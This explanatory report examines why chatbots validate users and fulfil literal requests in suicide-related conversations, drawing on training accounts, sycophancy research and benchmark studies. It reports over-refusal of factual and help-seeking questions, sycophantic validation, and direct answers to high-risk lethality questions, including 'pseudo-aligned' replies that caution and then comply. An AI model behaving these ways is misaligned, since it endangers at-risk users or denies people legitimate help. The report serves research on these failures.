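# Why language models tend to please and comply in sensitive conversations, including about suicide, and which training choices cause it

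## How chatbots are trained, and what "sycophantic" and "request-fulfilling" mean

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a product that a company builds around a large language model, a program that generates text a small piece at a time. People use chatbots for homework, code and cover letters, and also to talk about divorce, debt, illness and wanting to die. In all of these conversations, the models tend to agree with the user and supply what the user literally asks for. Most of the time this does no harm, and a program that ignored requests would be useless. But it can seriously harm a person at risk of suicide, because agreement can deepen hopelessness and a literal answer can provide information that the person should not have at that moment.

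Nearly all the evidence on how often this situation arises comes from one company, OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Australian Psychological Society converted the 0.15% into 1.2 million people a week, which implies some 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new share. At the old share, that would be about 1.35 million people.

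The October 2025 estimate still appears to be the latest. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, relied on it in August and noted that it rests on OpenAI's internal classifiers, which nobody has independently verified. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce 800,000 false alarms among 800 million users, equal to two thirds of the published count. The estimate can also be too low, since the 0.15% leaves out everyone who only hints at suicidal intent. Ordinary distress is far more common in these products than explicit suicidal intent. In the surveys that Diel and colleagues cite, between 24% and 48.7% of users turn to language models for their mental health.

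### From text predictor to product

Developers first build a **base model** by collecting a vast number of articles, books and websites and training a neural network on them to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network picks up linguistic rules and patterns in this way, which later training builds on. After this stage, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage, such as a recipe, a quarrel or a leaflet on suicide prevention. It is not yet an assistant, because it may answer a question or may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

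OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update it had to withdraw, describes the next steps in order. The first is **instruction tuning**, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the company trains the base model on a broad set of example requests with ideal responses written by people or existing models. After this training, the model's default response to a request is an attempt to fulfill it.

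A model can attempt a request in many ways, and **preference-based fine-tuning** changes which replies it tends to produce. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several replies to the same message. Developers use those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score new replies, and then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot to make the preferred replies more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Some developers use another language model to rank the replies, at an estimated tenth of the cost of human ranking.

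A chatbot's training depends a good deal on what its raters consider a good answer. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues trace the industry's usual standard, "helpful, honest and harmless", to a paper that defined helpfulness as clearly trying to do the task or answer the question the user has set, unless doing so would cause harm. An influential later project mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

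**Safety training** applies the same techniques to dangerous subjects, but the highest-scoring reply is sometimes one that doesn't give users what they asked for. Developers often mix it into the earlier stages of training instead of adding it at the end. For conversations about suicide, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies and had clinicians write ideal answers and rate the results. Anthropic said in a December 2025 post that it rewards Claude for appropriate answers. It determines what is appropriate partly from human preference data and partly from data it generates to reflect its own idea of Claude's character.

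The **finished product** adds parts around the trained model that change what a user sees without retraining anything. Claude receives a system prompt, standing instructions that precede every conversation and include guidance on sensitive subjects. A classifier, here a small separate model, scans conversations on the Claude website for signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner with helplines. The system prompt is the quickest part to change. When an OpenAI update went wrong in April 2025, the company edited the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the older model on Monday. Researchers who test a model through the developer interface may bypass some of these additions, so their results reflect the model more than the app.

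### Agreeing, validating and fulfilling

Writers often use "sycophancy" for three behaviours that can occur separately. The oldest research tests whether models agree with false claims. For example, a user says that Nice is the capital of France, and the tester checks whether the model agrees. These tests require the user to state a belief explicitly, and the belief must be one that someone can look up.

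*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) widened the idea of sycophancy to cover personal advice. It defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's "face", sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. In one example, a longboarder who has had bad falls and a near miss with a car asks how to become more fearless. A reply that lists tips for fearlessness accepts the user's framing, while one that calls the fear reasonable and protective challenges it. Across eight models, replies to about 3,000 advice questions accepted the user's framing 90% of the time, compared with 60% for human answers, and offered emotional validation 76% of the time, compared with 22%.

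The models in that comparison are now old. The validation figure also needs care because, as Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object in *FIGS*, Cheng's method counts acknowledging a feeling towards the sycophancy score, so a deserved kind word can count as a failure. The objection also applies to the method's later version, which still has validation among its four dimensions, as *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes it. A narrower definition avoids the problem by treating sycophancy as a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes, feels or wants *at the expense of truth or the user's interests*. Telling a grieving person that grief hurts would not count as sycophancy under this definition, because it is true and does not work against their interests.

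Request fulfilment means supplying what a message literally asks for, whatever the context suggests about the user's reasons. A model can do this without flattering the user or saying anything false. The clearest sign that this behaviour is distinct from sycophancy comes from the nonprofit research group Transluce, which in August 2026 published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users in a mental health crisis. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for instance by helping with creative writing whose details suggested that it was about the user's own death.

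Fulfilling a request is usually right, even when the request is about suicide. For example, someone who asks how common suicide is in their country should get a number. Studies of suicide-related questions therefore use the neutral term "direct response", which *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* defines as specific information or guidance related to the question. A direct response can be appropriate or harmful, depending on the question.

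An invented example shows how the behaviours differ. A student writes, "I failed the exam again, and they throw you out if you fail twice. I'm so ashamed that I'm going to stop seeing my friends. Write them a text saying I'm busy until summer." The university's rules actually allow a third attempt.

A reply that treats the expulsion as certain agrees with a false claim. A reply that calls dropping the friends a sensible way to protect oneself validates the plan, which is social sycophancy, even if it gets the exam rules right. A reply that contains only a friendly text about being busy until summer fulfils the request. It might well pass a test for sycophancy because it contains no praise and no opinion about the exam or the friends, but it also helps an ashamed person withdraw unnoticed.

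To be warm without being sycophantic, a reply could acknowledge that failing twice hurts, mention that the rules seem to allow another attempt, and suggest confirming that with the university. It could ask what makes seeing the friends feel so hard, and whether the shame ever turns into thoughts of suicide. It could then offer to help write to one friend about what happened, and leave the choice to the student. Only reciting the exam regulations would also avoid sycophancy, but it would be a poor answer. Pulipaka and colleagues use the term "paternalism trap" for replies that stick to the facts but sound cold or dismissive. Their example is a user who believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. The right reply says firmly that the earth is round and is kind about the humiliation. They use seven rules to score sycophancy and three separate rules to score how well a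 reply acknowledges the person.

### "Trained to please"

A common explanation for this behavior is that chatbots are trained to please, and so output whatever is most relevant to the request. Press accounts tend to include both ideas. For example, Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) presented Anthropic's research on how human feedback can encourage sycophantic answers alongside an expert's remark that language models are built to generate smooth, comprehensible text.

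The sentence makes two claims, one about relevance and one about pleasing. The first is that the model's output fits the wording of the request. That tendency should come from text prediction, where the best continuation is the one that fits what came before, and from instruction tuning, where nearly every example shows a request being fulfilled. The second is that the model tends to produce replies that people like. This requires training on information about what people like, which comes from preference-based fine-tuning and signals such as users' thumbs-up ratings.

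In the student's case, a tendency to give relevant replies would be enough to explain why a model writes the text to the friends, but not why it praises the decision to drop them. The two behaviors would also need different remedies. If the model writes the text because its training examples taught it to complete tasks, using raters who dislike flattery will not change that, but adding examples in which the model asks a question first might. The two causes overlap somewhat, because raters also like replies that address what they asked.

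"Relevant" is also ambiguous here. When someone in despair asks a chatbot to write a text message, a question about how they are coping is highly relevant to them but hardly relevant to the literal wording of the request. The explanation works only if relevance means fit with the wording, and training on good examples can change what fits.

### What clinicians want from a reply

The outline of a good response to someone at risk of suicide is fairly settled. *5 Action Steps to Help Someone Having Thoughts of Suicide* (2024), a guide for the general public from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), lists these steps: ask directly about suicide, listen without judgment, help keep the person safe, connect them with a crisis line or someone they trust, and follow up afterwards. Studies show that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour, though many people fear it will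 plant the idea. Keeping someone safe includes reducing their access to lethal means. A chatbot cannot physically remove them, so its nearest equivalent is to withhold information about them.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) turned similar principles into a chatbot test that practising clinicians helped to design. It checks whether the chatbot detects signs of risk, asks clarifying questions about them, guides the user to human care, stays supportive and suitably validating, and is open about the limits of AI without fuelling harmful behaviour. Detecting risk is different from predicting a death, which clinicians cannot do either. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes a founder of the first suicide prevention centre as saying that only three or four of a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over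 the next couple of years. Past behaviour is the best predictor, and most chatbots have no access to that history.

Giving only a crisis number does not meet this standard. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending the conversation with a number may amount to abandoning the user, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. Skilled therapists stay engaged without always agreeing. They acknowledge a patient's pain and also gently question distorted thoughts, for example by offering to look together at the evidence for the patient's belief that they are a burden.

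Clinicians agree less about individual replies. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 responses, they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Belli and colleagues found that raters were more consistent when the test split the judgement into a sequence of narrow, mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot had neglected a particular step.

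## How models answer requests about suicide

The simplest way to test how a chatbot handles suicide is to send it one message, with no earlier conversation, and read the reply. These tests miss how replies can get worse in long conversations, but researchers can repeat them thousands of times and compare models on identical wording. The tests also separate a model's tendency to fulfil requests from flattery and agreement fairly well, because a bare question gives it little to flatter or agree with.

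### Thirty questions, 30,000 replies

The fullest comparison of models and products is *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, which Jonathan Cantor of RAND, a US research organisation, and ten colleagues published in October 2026. They reused 30 questions from an earlier RAND study, in which three psychiatrists and ten psychologists had scored each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that a direct answer would do harm.

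The four very-low-risk questions ask for facts such as the number of suicides in the United States each year. The five low-risk questions include what to do about a friend who may be suicidal. Of the ten medium-risk questions, two come from or concern someone who is having suicidal thoughts and wants advice, and the others are about methods and access to them. Four of the five high-risk questions compare how lethal different methods are, and in the fifth a person who feels out of options asks whether suicide can be justified. Of the six very-high-risk questions, three ask for instructions and three for a technical fact related to lethality.

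In March 2026 the team tested five models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. They sent each model every question 100 times through the consumer website and 100 times through the developer interface (API), which other companies use to build products on the same model. This produced 30,000 replies. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each reply as direct or not, and human coders agreed with its label for 289 of a sample of 300 replies.

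Overall, 69.8% of the replies were direct. More than 40% of those direct replies were to the nine least risky questions, so the overall figure is not a failure rate. Through the developer interface, the models answered very-low-risk questions directly every time, high-risk questions 80.1% of the time and very-high-risk questions 24.8% of the time. In the apps, the corresponding rates were 99%, 48.4% and 4.6%.

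The averages hide large differences between models. Adding up the published results for individual questions gives these shares of direct responses:

| Model | High risk, developer interface | High risk, app | Very high risk, developer interface | Very high risk, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 61.4% | 40.6% | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.4% | 60.6% | 48.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.8% | 85.2% | 15.8% | 14.3% |
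| Grok 4.1 Fast | 98.8% | 17.6% | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.0% | 37.8% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| All five | 80.1% | 48.4% | 24.8% | 4.6% |

Gemini is the exception to the general pattern. Across all 30 questions, its app gave direct responses slightly more often than its developer interface did (76.7% against 71.0%), and most of that difference came from the high-risk questions. ChatGPT's app was also less cautious than its developer interface on the very-high-risk questions, though only by 35 replies to one.

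The models reliably turn down requests that are openly about carrying out a suicide, but they are far less consistent when an equally risky request looks like an ordinary factual question. Clinicians put both kinds of question in the highest risk group. Through the developer interface, all 743 direct responses to questions in that group were to the three that ask for a fact. The three that ask for instructions got no direct responses in 1,500 attempts through that interface and three in 1,500 attempts through the apps, all from Gemini.

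Among the direct responses to high-risk and very-high-risk questions, 67.5% also mentioned a crisis line or a mental health professional, and the rest gave no referral. A clinician would find it odd to combine a direct answer with a referral, since connecting someone with help and limiting their access to lethal means are supposed to work together. A reply that does both connects the person with help but undermines the effort to limit access.

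### What the gap between app and developer interface suggests

Cantor and colleagues conclude from the comparison that training has given the models some caution, because direct responses become rarer as the risk rises even through the developer interface, where the team added no safety layer. They also conclude that the apps add much more caution through system prompts, filters or prepared crisis messages. In a statistical model that accounts for the question's risk level and the chatbot, the odds of a direct response in an app were less than a tenth of those through the developer interface.

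The evidence for the first conclusion is strong. When a bare model answers every question about national suicide figures and none that asks for instructions, little except training can explain the difference. The team compared some replies collected through Amazon's cloud service with replies from Anthropic's own interface to check that the cloud service was not filtering the model's output.

The second conclusion is plausible for Claude, Grok and Llama, but it is hard to tell which part of each product is responsible. Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, publish their apps' system prompts, but OpenAI and Meta do not. Apps can also differ from the bare model in ways unrelated to safety. Some of the example replies mention web searches, and one that counted as indirect only reported a failed search and invited the user to rephrase the question.

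The effects of product and training are also hard to separate, because a system prompt works only if training has taught the model to follow such instructions. A refusal that appears when the prompt is present therefore still depends partly on training. The results for Gemini, and for ChatGPT at the highest risk level, show that what an app adds can make a model more forthcoming as well as less.

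The developer-interface runs had no system prompt, which makes them useful for studying training. Anthropic also tests Claude on suicide and self-harm without one, to get a clearer view of what it calls the model's "underlying tendencies". The runs are less useful for predicting how other companies' products will respond, because those companies can add their own instructions and filters. Cantor and colleagues expect such products to fall somewhere between the two sets of rates. They worry most about products whose makers never expected the subject to come up, such as a video game in which a child confides in a character that runs on one of these models.

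The measure records only whether a reply is direct, so a single population statistic followed by a helpline number counts the same as a long, detailed answer. The researchers did not grade how dangerous the direct responses were. A direct response is usually the right one for questions that seek advice or support, so a lower rate of direct responses to them can be a worse result.

The results also rest on only 30 questions. Asking each one 100 times shows how consistently a model responds to that wording, but not how it responds to other wordings. Llama's 16.7% in the very-high-risk group comes entirely from one of the six questions, which it answered every time. Six different questions could easily have produced zero or twice that figure, so small differences between models in this group mean little. The differences between Claude's two versions, and between Grok's two versions, are much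 larger and appear on several questions.

### Newer models are not steadily more cautious

In the earlier RAND study, Ryan McBain's team put the same 30 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024, also 100 times each and through developer interfaces, according to 404 Media. None of the three models gave a direct response to any very-high-risk question.

Below that level, whether the models answered directly had little to do with the clinicians' risk scores. ChatGPT answered 78% of the high-risk questions directly and 73% of the low-risk ones, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). HealthDay adds that the odds of a direct response did not differ significantly between very-low-risk questions and those rated low, medium or high. The models seemed to recognise the highest-risk questions but make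 few distinctions among the rest. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues found the same weakness in their wider research review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), which concludes that chatbots do best when the risk is obviously low or obviously high.

Seventeen months after McBain's test, through the same kind of access, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 48.2% of the very-high-risk questions and Gemini 3 Flash answered 15.8%. Both companies' earlier models had answered none. So a newer and more capable model can be more likely than its predecessor to supply a dangerous fact, at least without a system prompt.

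The rate at which OpenAI's models responded directly to high-risk questions rose and fell between versions. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) put the same 30 questions to three successive versions through the developer interface. GPT-5 gave direct responses to 33.6% of the high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 to 78.8% and GPT-5.2 to 56.2%. The table above continues the series with 61.4% for GPT-5.3. On the very-high-risk questions, the rate was close to zero for every version except GPT-5.1, which reached 13.7%, mostly because it answered one question 81% of the time.

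A second test by the same team ranked the three versions in the same order. It used prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and counted harmful replies instead of direct ones. On the suicide and self-harm prompts, 12% of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. All three scored close to 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, an older test of plainly unsafe requests. A company could therefore truthfully report a nearly perfect score on one test for a model that failed more than a quarter of the time on another.

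Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, and the paper compares Ash favourably with the GPT models. That comparison calls for careful reading, but Slingshot has no obvious interest in how the three GPT versions rank against each other. All three began as text predictors and OpenAI built them in quick succession, yet their rates on the same questions differ by a factor of two. The general nature of language models cannot explain that difference. Either the later training or the default settings must have changed, since Stamatis and colleagues ran each version at its default level of reasoning.

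### When a request does not look like a crisis

Researchers wrote the 30 RAND questions, and most people do not talk to chatbots that way. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of messages from 12 public datasets, which include counselling transcripts, support forum posts and synthetic conversations. They used GPT-4o mini to sort the sample into six kinds of mental health crisis and a no-crisis group. Of the 2,044 messages they kept, 380 expressed suicidal thoughts, 139 concerned self-harm and 1,231 showed no sign of crisis.

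Five models then replied to each message three times, with no instructions and no earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini scored the resulting 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Psychologists, mental health practitioners and academics who had experienced mental illness helped write the protocol it followed.

Most replies scored well. The share of harmful ones ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast, with GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout in between. These averages are lower because they include messages with no crisis. When messages were about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok's replies were harmful, compared with 4.8% of Llama's, 2.9% of GPT-4o mini's and 1.9% of DeepSeek's. GPT-5 nano's rate stayed below 1.2% in every category. For suicidal thoughts, the rates ranged from 0.35% for GPT-5 nano to 6.4% for Grok.

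These figures look much better than the RAND ones, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. Many of the messages in the datasets describe how someone feels, while most of the riskier RAND questions ask for information. "Harmful" is also a much stricter label than "direct".

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues read the replies and found that the models generally dealt well with people who said plainly that they were in distress. When a person in the same state asked for information instead, the models were more likely to give a neutral, technically accurate answer, with little or no attempt to ask about risk. The researchers stress that this happened even though the models could identify such messages as signs of a crisis. Grok and Llama often opened with a short caution and then supplied the details anyway, a pattern the researchers call pseudo-aligned because the caution makes the reply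 look safer than it is.

The evidence for this is limited, because the team did not count how often a model labelled a message as a crisis and then answered it. They tested three of the five models as labellers on 206 messages, using a prompt that defined each kind of crisis and asked the model to look for one. Each of the three agreed with the human experts at least as well, on average, as the experts agreed with one another. This shows that these models can recognise a crisis when asked to, but the models were not told to look for one when they replied to users. The study does not establish whether a model registers the danger while writing an ordinary reply, or why that might fail to change the reply.

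The automated scoring has limits too. GPT-4o mini came within one point of the human raters' scores 84% of the time, while the two raters came within one point of each other 95% of the time. GPT-4o mini also scored its own replies, but showed no sign of bias towards them, since they received the lowest average score of the five.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness in a setting that calls for caution. They examined whether chatbots could replace therapists, and gave the models a system prompt that summarised clinical guidelines, including one against enabling suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten test messages, two for each of five symptoms. In the published example for suicidal thoughts, the user mentions a recent personal setback and then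 asks a factual question. The user never mentions suicide, but a therapist would notice the possible risk from hearing the two together.

GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately to the messages about suicidal thoughts only around 80% of the time. Sixteen human therapists, given the full set of ten messages, responded appropriately 93% of the time. In one reply the paper describes, GPT-4o expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a professional and then answered the factual question. The largest Llama model also answered it, while the smaller ones did not, so the larger model was not more cautious in this case.

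Five commercial chatbots, most of them offered as therapists, did worse, responding appropriately to about half of the ten messages. The researchers could send each message to them only once, so the figure for any single chatbot is rough. The models are old, and only two messages represented suicidal thoughts. Still, Moore and colleagues had tried to get the best performance from the models. The system prompt greatly improved the results, which also supports the view that the developer-interface rates in the RAND study are close to a worst case.

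The failure was sycophancy in some of the study's other messages. One came from a user with a delusion, and an appropriate reply had to correct a plainly false belief. None of the models corrected it, though all of them invited the user to say more. GPT-4o replied appropriately to the two delusion messages only about 45% of the time. In the suicide example, the user stated no false belief, and the failure was fulfilling the request.

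Models can also distinguish good replies from bad ones fairly well. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, gave three models a standard exercise for training mental health staff. It contains 24 remarks from hypothetical patients, each with two possible replies from a clinician, which trainees rate from –3 to +3. The models' ratings correlated strongly with those of expert suicidologists (0.81 to 0.96). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were closer to the experts' than those of counsellors in an earlier study who had completed suicide intervention training.

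All three models, however, rated replies too highly, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on the seven-point scale. According to Zuromski and colleagues, later research found that chatbots consistently overrate replies that sound warm or validating, even when experts consider them clinically wrong. McBain and colleagues acknowledge that judging a reply is easier than writing one, but their result makes it harder to argue that models give bad answers simply because they lack the relevant knowledge.

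### Turning away harmless and help-seeking questions

A model can also fail by refusing. If it declines to say how common suicide is, a student or a worried parent has to look elsewhere. If it declines to advise someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, that person may not ask for help again. A chatbot that never answered would get a perfect score on a test that penalises only direct answers. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* therefore recommends that researchers count both harm and over-refusal as failures.

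Early chatbots often made this error. Between February and May 2024, Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks Zone*, entered ten suicide-related searches into five AI tools, three times each. They included some searches that people had typed before being hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Of the 150 replies, 79% were supportive in tone, but only 24% gave a crisis line number, 11% asked the user a question and 4% included any evidence-based suicide prevention, such as making a safety plan.

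The three OpenAI-based chat tools did not give a crisis line number in any of their 90 replies. Gemini gave a crisis line number in 29 of its 30 replies, but only six of the 30 were supportive. Harmful content appeared in 5% of the replies, all from Microsoft's Copilot and mostly in the web links it attached. Van Meter and colleagues concluded that developers had designed their tools to end discussion of suicide quickly, which left out information that could have helped.

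McBain's RAND study found signs of the same approach later that year. Gemini declined even to say which US state has the highest suicide rate, and its odds of answering a question directly were about a tenth of ChatGPT's across the study's 30 questions. When the models declined to answer, they usually gave a generic message about seeking help. PsyPost reports that ChatGPT's message directed users to an outdated hotline number.

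This problem has largely gone for factual questions. In the March 2026 tests, the five models directly answered the six questions about suicide statistics, warning signs and policy in 5,981 of 6,000 attempts. Gemini, which had previously declined to name the state, named it in 198 of 200 attempts. However, Gemini and Claude also became more likely to answer some of the very-high-risk questions over the same period. The two changes may have a common cause, such as training against needless refusals, but neither RAND study can show that.

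Models sometimes fail to respond directly to requests for help. Four of the 30 questions ask for advice or resources for someone who is suicidal, two rated medium-risk and two low-risk. The models gave a direct response to these questions 99.7% of the time through the developer interface but only 86% of the time in the apps, and Grok accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. Its app gave no direct response in 100 attempts when a user reported having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, and none in another 100 when the user asked what to recommend to someone having such thoughts. Through the developer interface, Grok gave a direct response every time.

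So in Grok's case, the product seems to have blocked help that the model would have given. The same app also reduced Grok's direct responses to very-high-risk questions from 43% to 2.7%, which suggests a control triggered more by the subject of suicide than by what the user needs. An indirect response can still be useful. One of the study's examples is a refusal to give mental health advice that still directs the user to an international suicide prevention organisation.

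Ash, the chatbot from Slingshot AI, raises a similar problem. It never gave a direct response to a high-risk question, and Stamatis and colleagues present its low rate of direct responses as a strength. But it also gave direct responses to only 5% of the very-low-risk questions and 27% of the low-risk ones, which include what to do about a friend who may be suicidal. A product for emotional support might reasonably respond to a question about statistics by asking how the user is. It is harder to see why it should hold back on how to help a friend, though the published rates do not show what it offered instead.

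Deflecting replies can also be safe but of little use. In *Between Help and Harm*, GPT-4o mini often told people in crisis that it was sorry but could not provide the help they needed, and then suggested a professional. Nearly 27% of its replies to suicidal messages scored in the middle of the scale, a much larger share than for the other models. Several models gave American helplines even though the researchers were working outside the United States. A model can be cautious without replying this way. GPT-5 nano had the lowest rate of harmful replies and the highest average score, and it often offered regional helplines and simple calming techniques.

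Even an accurate referral may achieve less than these scoring systems imply. Zuromski and colleagues, of the American helpline Crisis Text Line, describe interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots during a mental health crisis. The chatbots had referred them to crisis lines, but none reported using one, and some found the referral itself distressing.

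## How pretraining and instruction tuning make answering the default

Given any text, a base model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write a language model as a conditional distribution, π(y | x), which gives the probability of each possible reply y to a prompt x. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

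π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Pretraining adjusts the model to give higher probability to text that people wrote. A continuation scores well if it is likely, whether or not it would help the reader.

Suppose the student who failed the exam and wants to stop seeing friends types that message into a base model. On a forum, the next text might be a kind reply, a cruel one or another paragraph by the same student. In a novel, it might describe the student putting the phone down. The model gives each of these continuations some probability, and how much depends partly on the style of the message. A despairing message can make more despairing text likely, because someone who has written one despairing paragraph often writes another.

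That account of distressed messages is an inference from how the training works, and the published examples involve more ordinary requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares OpenAI's base model GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI built from it before ChatGPT existed. When asked in French for a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked what a list in some computer code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options, though it did answer that question about half the time. Both continuations are relevant to the prompt as text but don't do what the user wanted.

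### How a message becomes a task

Instruction tuning applies the same kind of calculation to example requests paired with ideal replies. Developers run the model on each pair, look up the probability it gave each token of the reply, and adjust the model to make those tokens more probable. In symbols, they minimise −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request and the sum runs over the reply's tokens yₜ. After training on many such pairs, the model's most likely response to a request is an attempt to carry it out.

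This takes little training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used around 13,000 prompts with example answers. For the largest model, this stage took about 0.13% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. The effect also spread beyond the examples. More than 96% of the data was in English and little of it concerned code, yet the finished InstructGPT could follow requests in French and explain programs.

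The instruction-tuning examples gave contractors few chances to demonstrate anything but doing the task. Contractors marked only 0.9% of the prompts as having sensitive content. Half the example answers to contractor-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, which leaves little room to ask how someone is before answering.

Gaps in the training examples can also make a model accept a user's framing. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. They suspected that this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. Their explanation does not depend on raters preferring agreement, but InstructGPT had also been through preference training, so the example does not show the effect of instruction tuning alone.

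### OpenAI's instructions to its labellers

The contractors also ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. For training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The evaluation guidelines let a much more helpful reply rank above a slightly safer one, except in high-stakes areas such as therapy and medical advice.

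Ouyang and colleagues had practical reasons for the difference. Training for harmlessness would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and which ones it should refuse depends on the product. They also worried that the model would start refusing innocent requests. They left the problem for later work and wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

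In toxicity tests, InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's when both models were instructed to write respectful text, and much more toxic when both were instructed to write toxic text. Without either instruction, their outputs were about equally toxic. Training had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to write toxic text.

Since then, developers have added safety training, and other language models now write much of the training data. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have published training recipes, go through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In nearly half of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs, a large model wrote the preferred reply and a small model wrote the rejected one, with no person choosing between them (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with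 Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*).

### The early dispute over base models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that base models are also sycophantic, which suggests that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. Their prompts introduced a user with a short biography and an opinion, then asked the model to choose between two answers. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), sided with the user far more often than smaller ones. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with none also sided with the user.

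In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of the same question sets on OpenAI's models and got a different result from Anthropic's. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%, and larger base models were no more sycophantic. Two later models that OpenAI had fine-tuned, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. Readers suggested that the scoring method or the exact ending of the prompt might explain the disagreement with Anthropic, but reruns with each change produced much the same numbers. Differences in the pretraining data could still explain it, but nobody has tested this on those models.

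In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that both scale and instruction tuning increased sycophancy. They compared Google's PaLM base models with Flan-PaLM, which was tuned on existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. The smallest Flan-PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model. Increasing model size from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised the rate by 19.8%, and increasing it to 540 billion raised the rate by another 10%.

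Wei and colleagues also showed Flan-PaLM models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them, but when the prompt said that the user (a mathematics professor in the published example) believed the sum, the models tended to agree. This tuning did not use human rankings of replies, so raters' preference for flattery is unlikely to be the cause. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models did not learn from the data to distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions. If so, a model may treat "I think this is true" as an instruction, and its tendency to fulfill requests would itself produce some sycophancy.

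### Following the same model through training

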